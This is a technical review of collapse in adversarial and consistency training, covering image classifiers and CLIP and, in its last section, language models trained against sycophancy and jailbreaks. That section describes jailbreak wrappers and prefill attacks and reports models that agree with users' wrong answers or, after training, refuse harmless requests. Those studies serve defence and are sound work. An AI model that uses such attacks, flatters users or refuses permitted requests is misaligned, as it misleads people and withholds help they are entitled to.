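The term I(x;z|x′) is the information in z that comes from the clean image x and is absent from the adversarial copy x′. I(x;x′) is the information the two images share, and I(x;x′|z) is the part of it missing from z. Yu and colleagues want to minimise both conditional terms, so that z keeps all the shared information and nothing else.

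In practice, their encoder outputs a probability distribution over z. They minimise the KL divergence between the distributions for x and x′, in both directions, and maximise I(z;z′). The average KL divergence is an upper bound on I(x;z|x′), because the encoder's output for x′ is one guess at the distribution of z, and I(x;z|x′) is the lowest average divergence that any guess based on x′ alone can have.

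Although this method starts from a bottleneck, it uses the same components as MIMAE-AT: labels, a consistency loss and a term that rewards mutual information between the two sides. Yu and colleagues report a better balance of clean and robust accuracy than earlier methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Their ablation experiments suggest that the shared representation matters most.

Adversarial training may also reduce information without a bottleneck term, as Terzi and colleagues have argued. *Exploring Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) compares estimates from ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The adversarially trained networks ended with less information about both the input and the label. Some of the lost information was therefore useful, which fits these networks' lower clean accuracy. The comparison is only rough because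 the course of training varied greatly between datasets, networks and layers.

### Which information should a network keep?

The two positions are compatible once the information about the image is divided into two parts. If the network computes Z from the image alone, then

I(X;Z) = I(Z;Y) + I(Z;X|Y)

I(Z;Y) is the information Z contains about the class, and I(Z;X|Y) is the surplus, the information Z contains about the image beyond its class. If an encoder keeps all CIFAR-10 training images distinct, Z contains 10.82 nats of information about the image, of which 2.30 concern the class and 8.52 are surplus. Perfect neural collapse removes only the surplus, while complete collapse removes both.

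A classifier should therefore keep the first part and can lose the second. Maximising I(X;Z) rewards both equally, which may be why the plain mutual-information term lowered accuracy in Zhou and colleagues' experiments. MIMAE-AT carries less of this risk because the mutual information between two predicted labels cannot exceed ln 10 (2.30 nats), so no more can be added once the predictions identify the class.

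A representation can keep all the class information while recording only one of several clues to the class. Jeong (2023), in *Enhancing Multiple Reliability Measures via Nuisance Extended Information Bottleneck*, argues that a robust representation should encode every signal in the input that correlates with the label, since a network that relies on a few shortcuts fails when those shortcuts change. Suppose that shape alone is enough to identify the class of every image, and so is texture alone. A representation that records only texture then has the full 2.30 nats of class information, but an attacker who can alter textures can remove all of it. Recording shape as well adds no class information on clean images, but it preserves some when the textures are altered.

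Reducing the surplus on clean images does not guarantee robustness either. A network can map every clean image of a dog to the same point, and a small perturbation can still move one of those images to the point for cats. A representation can also gain surplus without helping an attacker, for example by recording an image's brightness in a coordinate that the classifier ignores.

A more direct approach is to reduce the variation within each class on attacked images. The University of Waterloo master's thesis *Constraining Robust Information Quantities Improves Adversarial Robustness* does this with the output probabilities and also pushes the classes apart. For predictions, the surplus I(Ŷ;X|Y) is the average KL divergence between each image's prediction and the average prediction for its class, so making predictions within a class more alike lowers it. The thesis reports gains under AutoAttack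 of up to 1.70 points on CIFAR datasets and 1.63 on Tiny-ImageNet. These are the largest gains over several baselines, so they probably overstate the typical benefit.

### When a bottleneck causes collapse

An information bottleneck that is too strong removes class information as well as irrelevant information. Xu, Perin and Picek showed this by removing parts of the IB-RAR loss. They trained networks on clean, labelled CIFAR-10 images without adversarial training and tested them with a ten-step PGD attack.

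| Training loss | VGG16: clean / PGD | ResNet-18: clean / PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 89.99% / 0.10% | 92.19% / 0.00% |
| Labels, penalty on I(X;T) | 41.69% / 0.16% | 10.00% / 10.00% |
| Labels, reward for I(Y;T) | 91.50% / 0.06% | 92.75% / 0.00% |
| Labels, penalty and reward | 92.03% / 12.39% | 93.32% / 3.85% |
| Full IB-RAR, with channels switched off | 91.50% / 35.86% | 93.13% / 5.37% |

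With only the penalty, ResNet-18 scored exactly 10.00% on clean images and under every attack, as a constant classifier would. This was also the highest PGD accuracy in the ResNet-18 column, so the collapsed network would have ranked first on robust accuracy alone. VGG16 fell to 41.69% on clean images, which may reflect partial collapse. The reward for label information restored clean accuracy in both networks.

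The division into class information and surplus shows why a strong penalty is dangerous. With the best possible classifier, the cross-entropy loss equals H(Y) − I(Z;Y). Adding a penalty of α·I(X;Z) gives

H(Y) − (1 − α) · I(Z;Y) + α · I(Z;X|Y)

and a constant representation scores H(Y). A representation with 2.30 nats of class information and no surplus beats the constant for any α below 1. One with 8.52 nats of surplus beats it only if α is below 0.21. Between these values, a network that starts with a lot of surplus could lower its loss by discarding everything, even though discarding only the surplus would be better. These thresholds do not apply directly to IB-RAR, which uses HSIC and adds up penalties from several layers.

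Unreliable labels make collapse more likely. In *Is the Information Bottleneck Robust Enough?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested the variational information bottleneck without an attacker on CIFAR-10, with half the labels corrupted at random. An ordinary ResNet-34 reached 79.4% accuracy, while the bottleneck with a weight of 0.01 ended at 10.0%.

With so many wrong labels, even a perfect classifier's loss is only about half a nat lower than that of a classifier with constant output. At a weight of 0.01, the penalty cancels that advantage only if the measured information exceeds roughly 50 nats. The measured value can be that high because the variational method penalises an upper bound on I(X;Z), which can be much larger than the true value. The optimisation may also have failed for other reasons.

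The IB-RAR paper also reports a case where the information terms helped a network trained with labels escape collapse. When Xu and colleagues trained VGG16 with MART on SVHN, the accuracy kept returning to 19.587%, almost certainly because the network was labelling every image with the most common digit. Using the IB-RAR loss for the first epoch fixed this, but so did changing the learning rate or batch size, or training for a few more epochs.

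### Do the gains survive stronger attacks?

Adversarial logit pairing lost almost all of its reported robustness when Engstrom and colleagues attacked it. Its training loss included labels, which kept the network from collapsing but did not make it robust to that attack. First results can therefore overstate the robustness that a matching loss provides. MIMAE-AT also matches logits, so testing it against strong attacks is especially important.

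InfoAT's results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, given in the table, show how much the choice of attack can matter. InfoPGD is a version of PGD that targets InfoAT's weighted consistency loss along with the classification loss.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | InfoPGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 83.56% | 51.47% | 52.29% | 47.25% |
| TRADES | 82.21% | 53.92% | 54.49% | 49.59% |
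| MART | 79.24% | 56.01% | 56.63% | 48.45% |
| InfoAT | 83.23% | 57.95% | 57.08% | 49.67% |

InfoAT is 4.0 points more accurate than TRADES under PGD, but only 0.08 points more accurate under AutoAttack. That difference is eight of the 10,000 test images, and the paper does not report variation between runs. InfoAT's clean accuracy is one point higher at the same robustness. On WideResNet-34-10, InfoAT leads TRADES by 0.5 points under AutoAttack.

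The mutual-information estimate itself seems to matter little in InfoAT. In one experiment, the researchers replaced each image's entropy with a single MINE estimate for the whole batch. The best version reached 57.76% accuracy under PGD, 0.19 points below the original.

Baselines also differ between papers by more than the reported gains. Standard adversarial training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 reached 47.3% accuracy under AutoAttack in the InfoAT experiments but 39.0% in those of Zhou and colleagues. Their method reached 39.3%, eight points below the InfoAT baseline. Comparisons within each paper are still fair, but a small gain over a weak baseline may disappear when the baseline is better trained.

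IB-RAR has the same problem on CIFAR-100. It raised PGD accuracy from 9.7% to 16.6% with WideResNet-28-10, but standard adversarial training reached 26.5% in the InfoAT paper with the smaller ResNet-18, under an attack with twice as many steps.

The tests of IB-RAR did not include the full AutoAttack. They included FAB, one of its components, and a Carlini-Wagner attack that barely worked on ResNet-18, where it lowered the baseline's accuracy only from 75.1% to 74.1%. They left out AutoAttack's strongest part, the targeted versions of PGD, which aim for a particular wrong class. Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, describe these as very effective but computationally demanding, and the untargeted versions as fast but less effective. Their improved untargeted version comes close to the targeted one with less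 computation, so computing demands are becoming a weaker reason to leave such tests out.

An attack adapted to a defence is useful only if it is at least as strong as standard attacks. InfoPGD was weaker than ordinary 100-step PGD against InfoAT, lowering its accuracy to 57.08% rather than 56.15%. An attack on the whole IB-RAR loss reduced the accuracy of networks without adversarial training more than standard PGD did, which suggests that standard PGD had overstated their robustness. It did not further reduce the accuracy of adversarially trained networks. Xu, Perin and Picek note that targeting the information terms can make the attack less effective against the adversarially trained part of the defence.

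*MIMIR* (2023) reports a similar test. It pre-trains vision transformers with a penalty on the mutual information between the attacked image and the representation, then tests them against an attack that uses this mutual information to craft perturbations. The attack was only slightly stronger than standard PGD. Zhou and colleagues did not test an attack on their two critics. Such an attack could search for perturbations that change the prediction while keeping the natural score high and the adversarial score low.

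## Can collapse be prevented without mutual information?

Training can avoid collapse without class labels or a mutual-information term. The network can learn to match varied targets from a frozen model, or it can use an extra predictor to match one of its outputs to another that is held fixed. The loss can also penalize outputs that vary too little across inputs. Of these methods, frozen targets have the most evidence of working under adversarial attack, mainly from work on the image-text model CLIP.

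### Frozen targets

Let t(x) be a frozen model's representation of the clean image x. The new network f then minimises

E[ max_δ ‖f(x + δ) − t(x)‖² ]

If f gives the same vector c for every image, the attack cannot change the output, and the loss is

E‖c − t(x)‖² = ‖c − t̄‖² + E‖t(x) − t̄‖²

where t̄ is the average target. The first term is zero when c = t̄, so the best constant has a loss equal to the second term, which is the total variance of the targets. Under an ordinary consistency loss, the same constant would score zero.

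Suppose ten equally common classes have targets of length 1 at right angles to each other. The mean target t̄ has squared length 0.1, so the best constant output has a loss of 0.9. Partial collapse also raises the loss. If the network maps cats and dogs to the same point, the best choice is the midpoint of their targets. The squared distance is then 0.5 for a fifth of the images, which adds 0.1 to the loss.

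The protection against collapse is weaker when the targets resemble each other. For targets of length 1, the variance equals 1 minus the average cosine similarity between two random images' targets. If that average is 0.95, a constant output can have a loss as low as 0.05.

A strong attack can also make it worthwhile to drop part of the target. Suppose one coordinate of the target is +a for half of the images and −a for the rest, and an attack can shift the network's copy of it by up to d. If the network scales its copy by s, between 0 and 1, the worst-case squared error is

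((1 − s)·a + s·d)²

A full copy (s = 1) is best when d is smaller than a. When d is larger, the best choice is s = 0, which makes the coordinate constant. A frozen target therefore preserves only the features that the network can compute robustly enough.

### A predictor and a stop-gradient

SimSiam, a label-free method that Chen and He introduced in 2021, needs no frozen model and doesn't push different images apart. It takes two randomly altered copies of an image, a and b, and passes their representations through a small predictor network. With all vectors scaled to length 1, the loss is

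−p_a · sg(z_b) − p_b · sg(z_a)

where z is a representation, p is the predictor's output and sg is the stop-gradient. If every z and p is the same vector, the loss is −2, its lowest possible value. The collapsed solution still exists, but training usually avoids it.

SimSiam needs both the predictor and the stop-gradient to avoid collapse. Without a predictor, the gradients of the two halves of the loss add up to the gradient of the plain matching loss, so the stop-gradient changes nothing. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?*, measured 66.6% accuracy for SimSiam. Accuracy fell to 1%, chance level for a hundred classes, when they removed both parts, used the predictor on both sides, or moved the stop-gradient to the predictor's input.

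Researchers disagree about why this works. Chen and He suggested that SimSiam alternates between finding a target vector for each image and moving the network's outputs towards those targets. The best target is the image's average representation over all random alterations, and they proposed that the predictor estimates this average. In support, they showed that a moving average of each image's past representations can replace the predictor.

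Zhang and colleagues object that the moving average is on the fixed side of the comparison, while the predictor is on the trained side. When they computed the average directly from 10 or 25 altered copies of each image in the same batch, the network still collapsed. With the moving average, it reached 46.6%. The moving average may help because it includes outputs from older weights, much like the older teachers that prevented collapse in the DINO experiments.

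Their own explanation splits each representation into the batch average and a remainder. Collapse means the average dominates the remainder. According to their analysis, the predictor adds a component to the gradient that reduces the average and makes the output dimensions less correlated. InfoNCE has the same two effects.

They tested the first effect with a simple loss that subtracts a random other image's representation from the target. Subtracting only the batch average raised accuracy from 36.2% to 47.4%, but the network collapsed when they subtracted only the remainder. A predictor that only adds a single vector was also enough to prevent collapse.

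These experiments count strongly against the averaging explanation. The alternative explanation describes the forces that act during training, but it doesn't guarantee that they will always be strong enough to prevent collapse. An attack can upset the balance between them, as it did in 3SAT when the adversarial distance had full weight from the start. AR-AT also uses a stop-gradient and a predictor, but its training on class labels already penalises a constant representation.

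### Variance and covariance penalties

VICReg penalises low variety directly. For two batches of representations Z and Z′ with d dimensions, its loss is

α · Dist(Z, Z′) + μ · [V(Z) + V(Z′)] + ν · [C(Z) + C(Z′)]

V(Z) = (1/d) Σⱼ max(0, 1 − std(Zⱼ))
C(Z) = (1/d) Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cov(Zᵢ, Zⱼ)²

Dist is the average squared distance between partners, and α, μ and ν are weights. V penalises any dimension whose standard deviation is below 1, and C penalises dimensions that vary together, to prevent redundancy. A constant output has C = 0 but V close to 1, so only the variance term rules it out.

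Barlow Twins achieves both with one matrix. Let Rᵢⱼ be the correlation between dimension i of the first copy's representation and dimension j of the second copy's. The loss is

Σᵢ (1 − Rᵢᵢ)² + λ · Σᵢ≠ⱼ Rᵢⱼ²

It is zero when each dimension agrees perfectly across the two copies and is uncorrelated with every other dimension.

Hua and colleagues found that removing correlations helps more when there are more output dimensions. It raised a linear classifier's accuracy by 3 points with two dimensions, from 69.5% to 72.5%, and by 13.6 points with 128.

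Some researchers interpret these penalties as a way to maximise information. The interpretation is exact in one case. If Z is Gaussian with covariance matrix Σ, and each dimension also has independent noise of variance σ², the mutual information between Z and its noisy copy is

½ ln det(I + Σ/σ²)

For fixed variances, this is largest when all covariances are zero. For two dimensions with variance 1 and σ² = 0.1, it falls from 2.40 nats with no correlation to 1.57 nats at a correlation of 0.99.

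Without the Gaussian assumption, low VICReg penalties don't guarantee high mutual information. For example, seven independent coin flips, written as +1 or −1, can produce 127 coordinates if each coordinate is the product of a different nonempty subset of the flips. These coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1, so VICReg's penalties are zero. But they carry only 7 ln 2 ≈ 4.85 nats, while 127 independent flips would carry 88. Conversely, halving every coordinate leaves the exact mutual information unchanged but raises VICReg's variance penalty. The penalties are better understood as a measure of spread, which rises with mutual information only under certain assumptions.

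There is little evidence on how well the VICReg and Barlow Twins penalties work under attack. The DeACL experiments used the two methods only to produce the frozen targets, so the results don't show whether the penalties would prevent collapse during adversarial training.

### Making CLIP robust with a frozen copy

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, trained on 400 million image-text pairs to give matching images and texts similar vectors, called embeddings. To classify an image, it embeds a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" for each class and picks the class whose phrase embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image embedding. It can therefore handle classes that nobody specified during training, an ability called zero-shot classification. Several larger models that answer questions about pictures, including LLaVA, use CLIP's image encoder.

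TeCoA, the first method for making this encoder robust, uses class labels. It trains on adversarial ImageNet images with a cross-entropy loss over the cosine similarities to the thousand class phrases. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust CLIP* that this loss does not account for the effect on texts outside those phrases, or for the length of the image embedding, which models such as LLaVA use.

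Their alternative, FARE, matches the embedding of each attacked image to the original encoder's embedding of the clean image:

max_δ ‖φ(x + δ) − φ_orig(x)‖²

Because δ = 0 is among the allowed perturbations, a low loss also keeps the embeddings of clean images close to those from the original encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that an image's cosine similarity to any text changes by at most 2/‖φ_orig(x)‖ times the distance between its old and new embeddings. If the original embedding has length 10 and moves by 1, the similarity changes by at most 0.2. Models built on the original encoder can therefore use the new one without retraining. FARE needed two passes through ImageNet, which took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

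*Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (Nguyen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared FARE with three text-guided methods. PMG adds to TeCoA a penalty for departing from the original CLIP's predictions, and TGA adds guidance about which parts of the image matter. The paper's own method, CARE, trains a TeCoA encoder and a FARE encoder side by side, keeps their outputs on clean images similar, and averages their weights. All the encoders in the table are small ViT-B/32 models, trained on ImageNet with ε = 4/255 and tested with AutoAttack at the same strength.

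| Method | ImageNet: clean / AutoAttack | Average of 13 other datasets: clean / AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 57.8% / 28.6% | 40.7% / 23.0% |
| PMG | 57.0% / 27.4% | 42.6% / 24.0% |
| TGA | 57.9% / 28.8% | 40.9% / 23.3% |
| FARE | 52.7% / 19.1% | 47.6% / 23.5% |
| CARE | 61.1% / 25.4% | 49.1% / 25.6% |

The text-guided methods do better than FARE on ImageNet, whose labels they trained on. On the other datasets, FARE's clean accuracy is five to seven points higher than theirs, and its robustness is about the same. CARE, which combines labels with frozen targets, has the highest clean accuracy on both ImageNet and the other datasets, which suggests that labels and frozen targets preserve partly different information.

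FARE depends more than TeCoA on the strength of the training attack. Nguyen and colleagues also trained the larger ViT-L/14 encoder with ε = 2/255 and tested it at 4/255. On the 13 other datasets, FARE's robust accuracy was 20.5%, compared with 27.0% for TeCoA. When they trained with both methods at 4/255, FARE reached 32.4% and TeCoA 31.9%.

The advantage of label-free matching on new tasks also appears outside CLIP. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (2026) compares supervised and label-free training as ways to make an image tokenizer robust. An image tokenizer is a network that turns pictures into sequences of symbols. Supervised training gave the best clean and robust accuracy on its own classification task, but when the researchers put that tokenizer into another model, clean performance on other tasks dropped severely. Label-free training avoided this drop.

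### Does the target have to be frozen?

Some later papers write FARE's loss with the current encoder on both sides, which would make a constant encoder optimal. Hossain and Imteaj (2024) describe FARE this way in *Sim-CLIP*, and their own method, unlike FARE, has no frozen target. It maximises the cosine similarity between the current encoder's clean and attacked embeddings, with a stop-gradient on each side in turn but no predictor.

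Without a predictor, the stop-gradient cannot have prevented collapse. A more likely reason is that training started from a working CLIP encoder and lasted only two epochs at a low learning rate, which may have left too little time for collapse.

Hossain and Imteaj report that Sim-CLIP is more robust than FARE, but their attack seems to have been weak. They tested LLaVA on image captions from the COCO dataset, using CIDEr, a score for how closely a caption matches human ones. With FARE's encoder, LLaVA scored 105.2 under attack at ε = 2/255, while Schlarmann and colleagues measured 53.6 for the same combination at that strength. The original CLIP encoder also scored much higher in Hossain and Imteaj's tests, at 21.8 compared with 4.0.

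The choice of frozen target also matters. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting* (Naghavian and Tavassolipour, 2025) matches the new encoder's embedding of an attacked image to the original encoder's embedding of the same attacked image. This term still penalizes a constant embedding, but it is zero for the original, fragile encoder. It can preserve what CLIP learned, while the robustness has to come from the labelled loss and from another term that matches predictions on attacked images to CLIP's predictions on clean ones.

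### Contrastive fine-tuning of CLIP

None of these papers compares its safeguard with a mutual-information term on the same network, data and attack. The nearest comparison is in *Finetune Like You Pretrain* by Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026). Their method, AdvFLYP, continues CLIP's contrastive training with adversarial images. It applies InfoNCE to batches of 256 image-caption pairs, matching images to captions and captions to images, so an encoder that maps every image to the same vector has a high loss.

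The table shows averages over 14 datasets. All methods use a ViT-B/32 encoder trained at ε = 1/255, and the AutoAttack tests use the same strength.

| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 62.03% | 0.05% |
| FARE | 59.45% | 20.97% |
| TeCoA | 51.35% | 32.17% |
| PMG | 54.25% | 33.89% |
| AdvFLYP | 54.27% | 34.94% |
| AdvFLYP with embedding matching | 57.50% | 35.01% |
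| AdvFLYP with embedding and prediction matching | 55.84% | 37.74% |

AdvFLYP, which uses contrastive training, gave 14 points more robustness than FARE but 5 points less clean accuracy. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the information term, because AdvFLYP trained on a million captioned web images and the other methods trained on ImageNet. When Xing and colleagues trained on ImageNet with generated captions, the model still beat earlier methods, but by a smaller margin. The text encoder also stayed frozen, so the captions provided fixed, varied targets.

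FARE is also much less robust here than TeCoA, whereas Nguyen and colleagues found the two about equally robust outside ImageNet. Xing and colleagues trained with only two PGD steps at a quarter of the strength, which may have put FARE at a disadvantage.

The last two rows suggest that a contrastive loss and frozen targets can work together. Embedding matching pulls each attacked image's embedding towards both the frozen encoder's embedding of the same attacked image and the current encoder's embedding of the clean image. This raised clean accuracy by three points but barely changed robustness, and most of the robustness gain came from prediction matching. Xing and colleagues did not test the frozen part of either term separately.

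### When self-supervised targets failed

Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, report a case where frozen targets made training fail. Their method adds an alignment term to labelled adversarial training with the TRADES loss:

L_TRADES − λ · cos( g(h(x′)), t(x) )

Here h(x′) is the classifier's representation of the attacked image, g is a small trainable network, and t(x) comes from a frozen diffusion model that was trained to remove noise from images.

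On CIFAR-10 without synthetic training images, the method with diffusion targets raised clean accuracy from 84.6% to 89.2% and AutoAttack accuracy from 55.3% to 57.7%. The classifier needed 42 principal components (the directions of greatest variance) to keep 99% of its clean accuracy, compared with 14 when trained without the alignment term. The network trained without the term had not collapsed, since nine dimensions are enough to separate ten classes perfectly, but the frozen target made the representation more varied.

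Huang and colleagues then replaced the diffusion targets with features from DINOv3, MAE and CLIP in their ImageNet experiments. Every run failed within the first few epochs. Lowering λ from 1.2 to 0.6, 0.3 or 0.1 did not help.

The paper calls this a collapse, but the only symptom it reports is that the adversarial training loss did not decrease. It gives no variance, effective rank or accuracy for these runs. A constant output would keep the loss near ln 1000 ≈ 6.91 nats for ImageNet's thousand classes, but unstable or diverging training could also stop the loss from decreasing. The paper therefore shows that optimisation failed, but not whether the representations became constant.

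The alignment term might not have prevented collapse to a constant representation. For targets of length 1, the best constant has an average cosine similarity to the targets equal to the square root of the average similarity between different images' targets. If different images' targets have an average similarity of 0.5, the constant scores 0.71 out of a possible 1, so at λ = 0.1 its penalty is only 0.03. The loss on the labels would still have penalised it much more.

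Huang and colleagues attribute the failure to a conflict between robustness and features that were never trained on noisy images. That may be right, but it is surprising that a term with so small a weight caused failure every time. At λ = 0.1 its value can change by at most 0.2, though its gradient could still be large if the representations were short. The failure also doesn't show that such features are generally unsuitable. DINOv3 worked well as a starting point for the classifier in the same study, and FARE successfully uses CLIP's embeddings as targets. FARE has the advantage of starting from an exact copy of the target network, so its loss on clean images begins at zero.

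### Costs and blind spots

A frozen target can only pass on distinctions that the original model makes. For example, Nguyen and colleagues tested the original ViT-L/14 CLIP encoder on PCAM, a set of tissue scans with two equally common classes, and it scored 52.0% on clean scans, barely better than guessing. After FARE training at ε = 4/255, accuracy was 50.0% on clean scans and 50.2% under attack at both 2/255 and 4/255. The classifier was almost certainly giving nearly every scan the same label.

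The encoder as a whole had not collapsed, since it scored 96.0% on clean STL-10 images. But the 50.2% was the highest robust accuracy on PCAM, and it raises FARE's average. Without PCAM, FARE's lead over TeCoA at 4/255 shrinks from 0.5 points to less than 0.1.

A model can also lose distinctions that its target does make. On clean images from EuroSAT, a satellite image dataset, the original encoder scored 62.6% and the FARE encoder 18.3%. FARE matches embeddings only on its training images, which here came from ImageNet and mostly show everyday objects and animals, so a low training loss doesn't ensure a close match on satellite images.

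A network can be accurate without being a good target. Huang and colleagues trained a network to classify noisy images, and it was about as accurate as a linear classifier on the diffusion features. Using it as a target, however, lowered the classifier's AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 62.6%, from 63.4% without a target, while using the diffusion model raised it to 64.1%. The network also made the classifier more sensitive to fine detail.

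The extra computation during training is modest if a suitable model already exists. The diffusion target increased training time by about 4% on CIFAR-10 and 13% on ImageNet. SimSiam and the variance penalties need no pretrained target, so they are more useful when there is no such model.

Variance penalties have a different weakness because useless variation can satisfy them. A network could use its dimensions to encode brightness, colour balance and the position of the main object. Average brightness is especially easy to keep stable under attack, because a perturbation of 8/255 can change it by at most 8/255. Small batches are also a problem. With 64 images and 128 dimensions, the measured covariance matrix has at most 63 independent directions, so no encoder can give every dimension a variance of 1 and keep them all uncorrelated within the batch.

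## Does consistency training collapse language models?

Most language models have kept their general abilities after consistency training, but some began to refuse many harmless requests, and one could barely answer test questions. The usual methods compare the model with a frozen copy of itself or with stored replies, so giving the same output for every prompt rarely results in zero loss. The main exception is jailbreak training in which every stored reply is a refusal.

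### From altered pixels to wrapped prompts

An attack on a language model adds words to the prompt, since text has no pixels to shift by 8/255. The model gets a plain prompt and a wrapped copy, which contains the same request plus text that should make no difference. For example, a user may say which answer to a multiple-choice question they prefer, and many models then agree even when the user is wrong, a failure called sycophancy. A jailbreak wraps a dangerous request in a story or role play to get the model to answer something it would otherwise refuse.

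Consistency training teaches the model to treat the wrapped prompt like the plain one. Unlike PGD, it usually doesn't search for the worst attack on the current weights. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner et al., 2025) prepared the wrappers before training and kept only the jailbreaks that had worked on the initial model. A model that resists such wrappers may still fail against an attacker who adapts.

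### Matching replies

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which James Chua and colleagues proposed in 2024, matches the model's replies in three steps:

1. Give each plain prompt to the initial model and store its reply.
2. Pair that reply with the wrapped version of the prompt.
3. Fine-tune the model to produce the stored reply when it sees the wrapped prompt, using cross-entropy.

The target is stored text, so it doesn't change as the model trains. Let X be the prompt and Y the stored reply. A model that ignores its prompt has a loss of at least H(Y), while a model that reproduces the initial model's behaviour has a loss of H(Y|X). The penalty for ignoring the prompt is therefore at least H(Y) − H(Y|X), which is the mutual information I(X;Y). For multiple-choice questions with four equally common answers, the answer letter alone contributes ln 4 ≈ 1.39 nats. But if every stored reply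 is the same refusal, the mutual information is zero, and a model that always gives this refusal has the lowest possible loss.

The jailbreak data of Irpan and colleagues come close to that case. The data include only prompts that the initial model refused when plain but answered when wrapped in a jailbreak, so every target is a refusal. Real refusals often name the topic, so matching them requires some information from the prompt, but nothing in these data penalises refusing a harmless request.

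### Matching activations

Irpan and colleagues also introduced activation consistency training (ACT), which works on the residual stream. This is the vector that a language model keeps for each token and that every layer adds to. Let h(p) be this vector for prompt p at a given layer and token. ACT minimises

E[ ‖h_θ(wrapped) − sg(h_init(plain))‖² ]

averaged over layers and matching tokens. The target comes from a frozen copy of the initial model, so the best constant has a loss equal to the variance of that model's activations. With targets from the current model, a constant would have zero loss despite the stop-gradient sg.

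The two prompts differ in length, so ACT compares only the tokens they share at the end. Training became unstable when Irpan and colleagues tried to match all positions. If a jailbreak adds text at the end, the shared part may shrink to a single end marker. That marker is the same in every prompt, so its activation can differ between requests only through attention, which carries information from one token to another. A collapse in ACT would therefore be easiest to see at that marker.

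Before training with ACT, Irpan and colleagues tested the effect of matching activations perfectly. They ran Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on wrapped questions and replaced its activations with those from the plain versions. The model then avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. Replacing the activations in only one layer gave 65%. The replacement activations preserve whatever the model computed from the plain question, so this method reduces sycophancy without any collapse.

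*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to two other parts of the network. One version uses cosine distance to match the activations inside the MLP blocks, which process each token separately. The other matches attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. Both versions train only a small add-on called an adapter. Switching the adapter off recovers the original model, which supplies the targets. Constant activations would therefore give zero loss only if the original model's activations all pointed the same way, and constant attention weights only if its attention pattern never changed.

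An activation loss can also be zero before training begins. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply, for instance "Yes, absolutely". Tokens in the prompt can't attend to later text, so their activations are the same with or without the attack, and a loss on them is zero even though the model is vulnerable. BCT trains on the reply itself. In Gautam and colleagues' tests, prefill attacks raised compliance by 52 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B and 36 in Gemma 3 27B, and BCT removed the increase.

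That experiment used a small additional loss on labelled refusals to stop the plain and attacked outputs from "collapsing into a uniform compliance pattern". The plain outputs came from the frozen model, so only the attacked outputs could have changed. The paper reports no run without this loss, so its effect is unknown.

### Learning from the model's own replies

BCT trains on replies that the model wrote before training. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, instead use replies from the current model. At each step, the current model (the student) replies to the wrapped prompt. A frozen copy of the initial model (the teacher) sees the plain prompt and computes how likely it would have been to write each token of that reply. Training lowers

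log π_student(token | wrapped) − log π_teacher(token | plain)

The sum of this quantity over a reply, averaged over many replies, is the KL divergence from the student's distribution to the teacher's. A student that replies in the same way to every prompt therefore has zero loss only if the teacher does too.

The on-policy loss penalizes stock replies less than BCT does because of the direction of its divergence. Suppose the teacher gives a stock refusal to half of the dangerous requests at random and a tailored one to the rest. A student that always gives the stock refusal has an on-policy loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. Its BCT loss would be very large, because it would assign almost no probability to the tailored refusals, which make up half of the stored replies. On-policy training still has advantages in other respects.

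### What collapse looks like in a chatbot

A completely collapsed chatbot would give every prompt the same reply, or draw each reply from the same distribution. Partial collapse is more plausible. The model might stop distinguishing a dangerous request from a harmless one that sounds dangerous, or answer a group of questions with one stock phrase.

As with image classifiers, a useless model can score well on consistency. A model that refuses everything has a jailbreak success rate of 0%. On four-option questions, a model that always answers "A" picks the user's wrong suggestion about a quarter of the time, so it avoids sycophancy in about 75% of cases, compared with 67.8% for untrained Gemma 3 27B in tests by Irpan and colleagues. The model that always answers "A" would also have a perfect score on two measures that Han and colleagues use: how often the answer stays the same after wrapping,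 and how much wrapping raises the share of answers that follow the suggestion.

The problem shows up when the models are tested on harmless requests and general knowledge questions. The first model would answer none of the harmless requests, and the second would score about 25% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

Over-refusal is a warning sign of collapse but doesn't prove it. A model can represent two requests very differently and still refuse both, just as an image classifier's last layer can map different representations to the same class.

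### Jailbreaks, harmless requests and general ability

The table shows results from Irpan and colleagues. The ClearHarm prompts are dangerous requests, wrapped here in jailbreaks, and the WildguardTest prompts are human-labelled jailbreak attempts. The last two columns use harmless requests that look dangerous. The final row shows what a model that refuses everything would score.

| Model and training | ClearHarm: jailbreak success | WildguardTest: jailbreak success | XSTest: harmless requests answered | WildJailbreak: harmless requests answered |
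|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, before training | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B, before training | 76.4% | 55.5% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B, ACT | 56.3% | 38.7% | 94.2% | 100.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, BCT | 11.0% | 18.4% | 93.0% | 89.4% |
| Refuses everything | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

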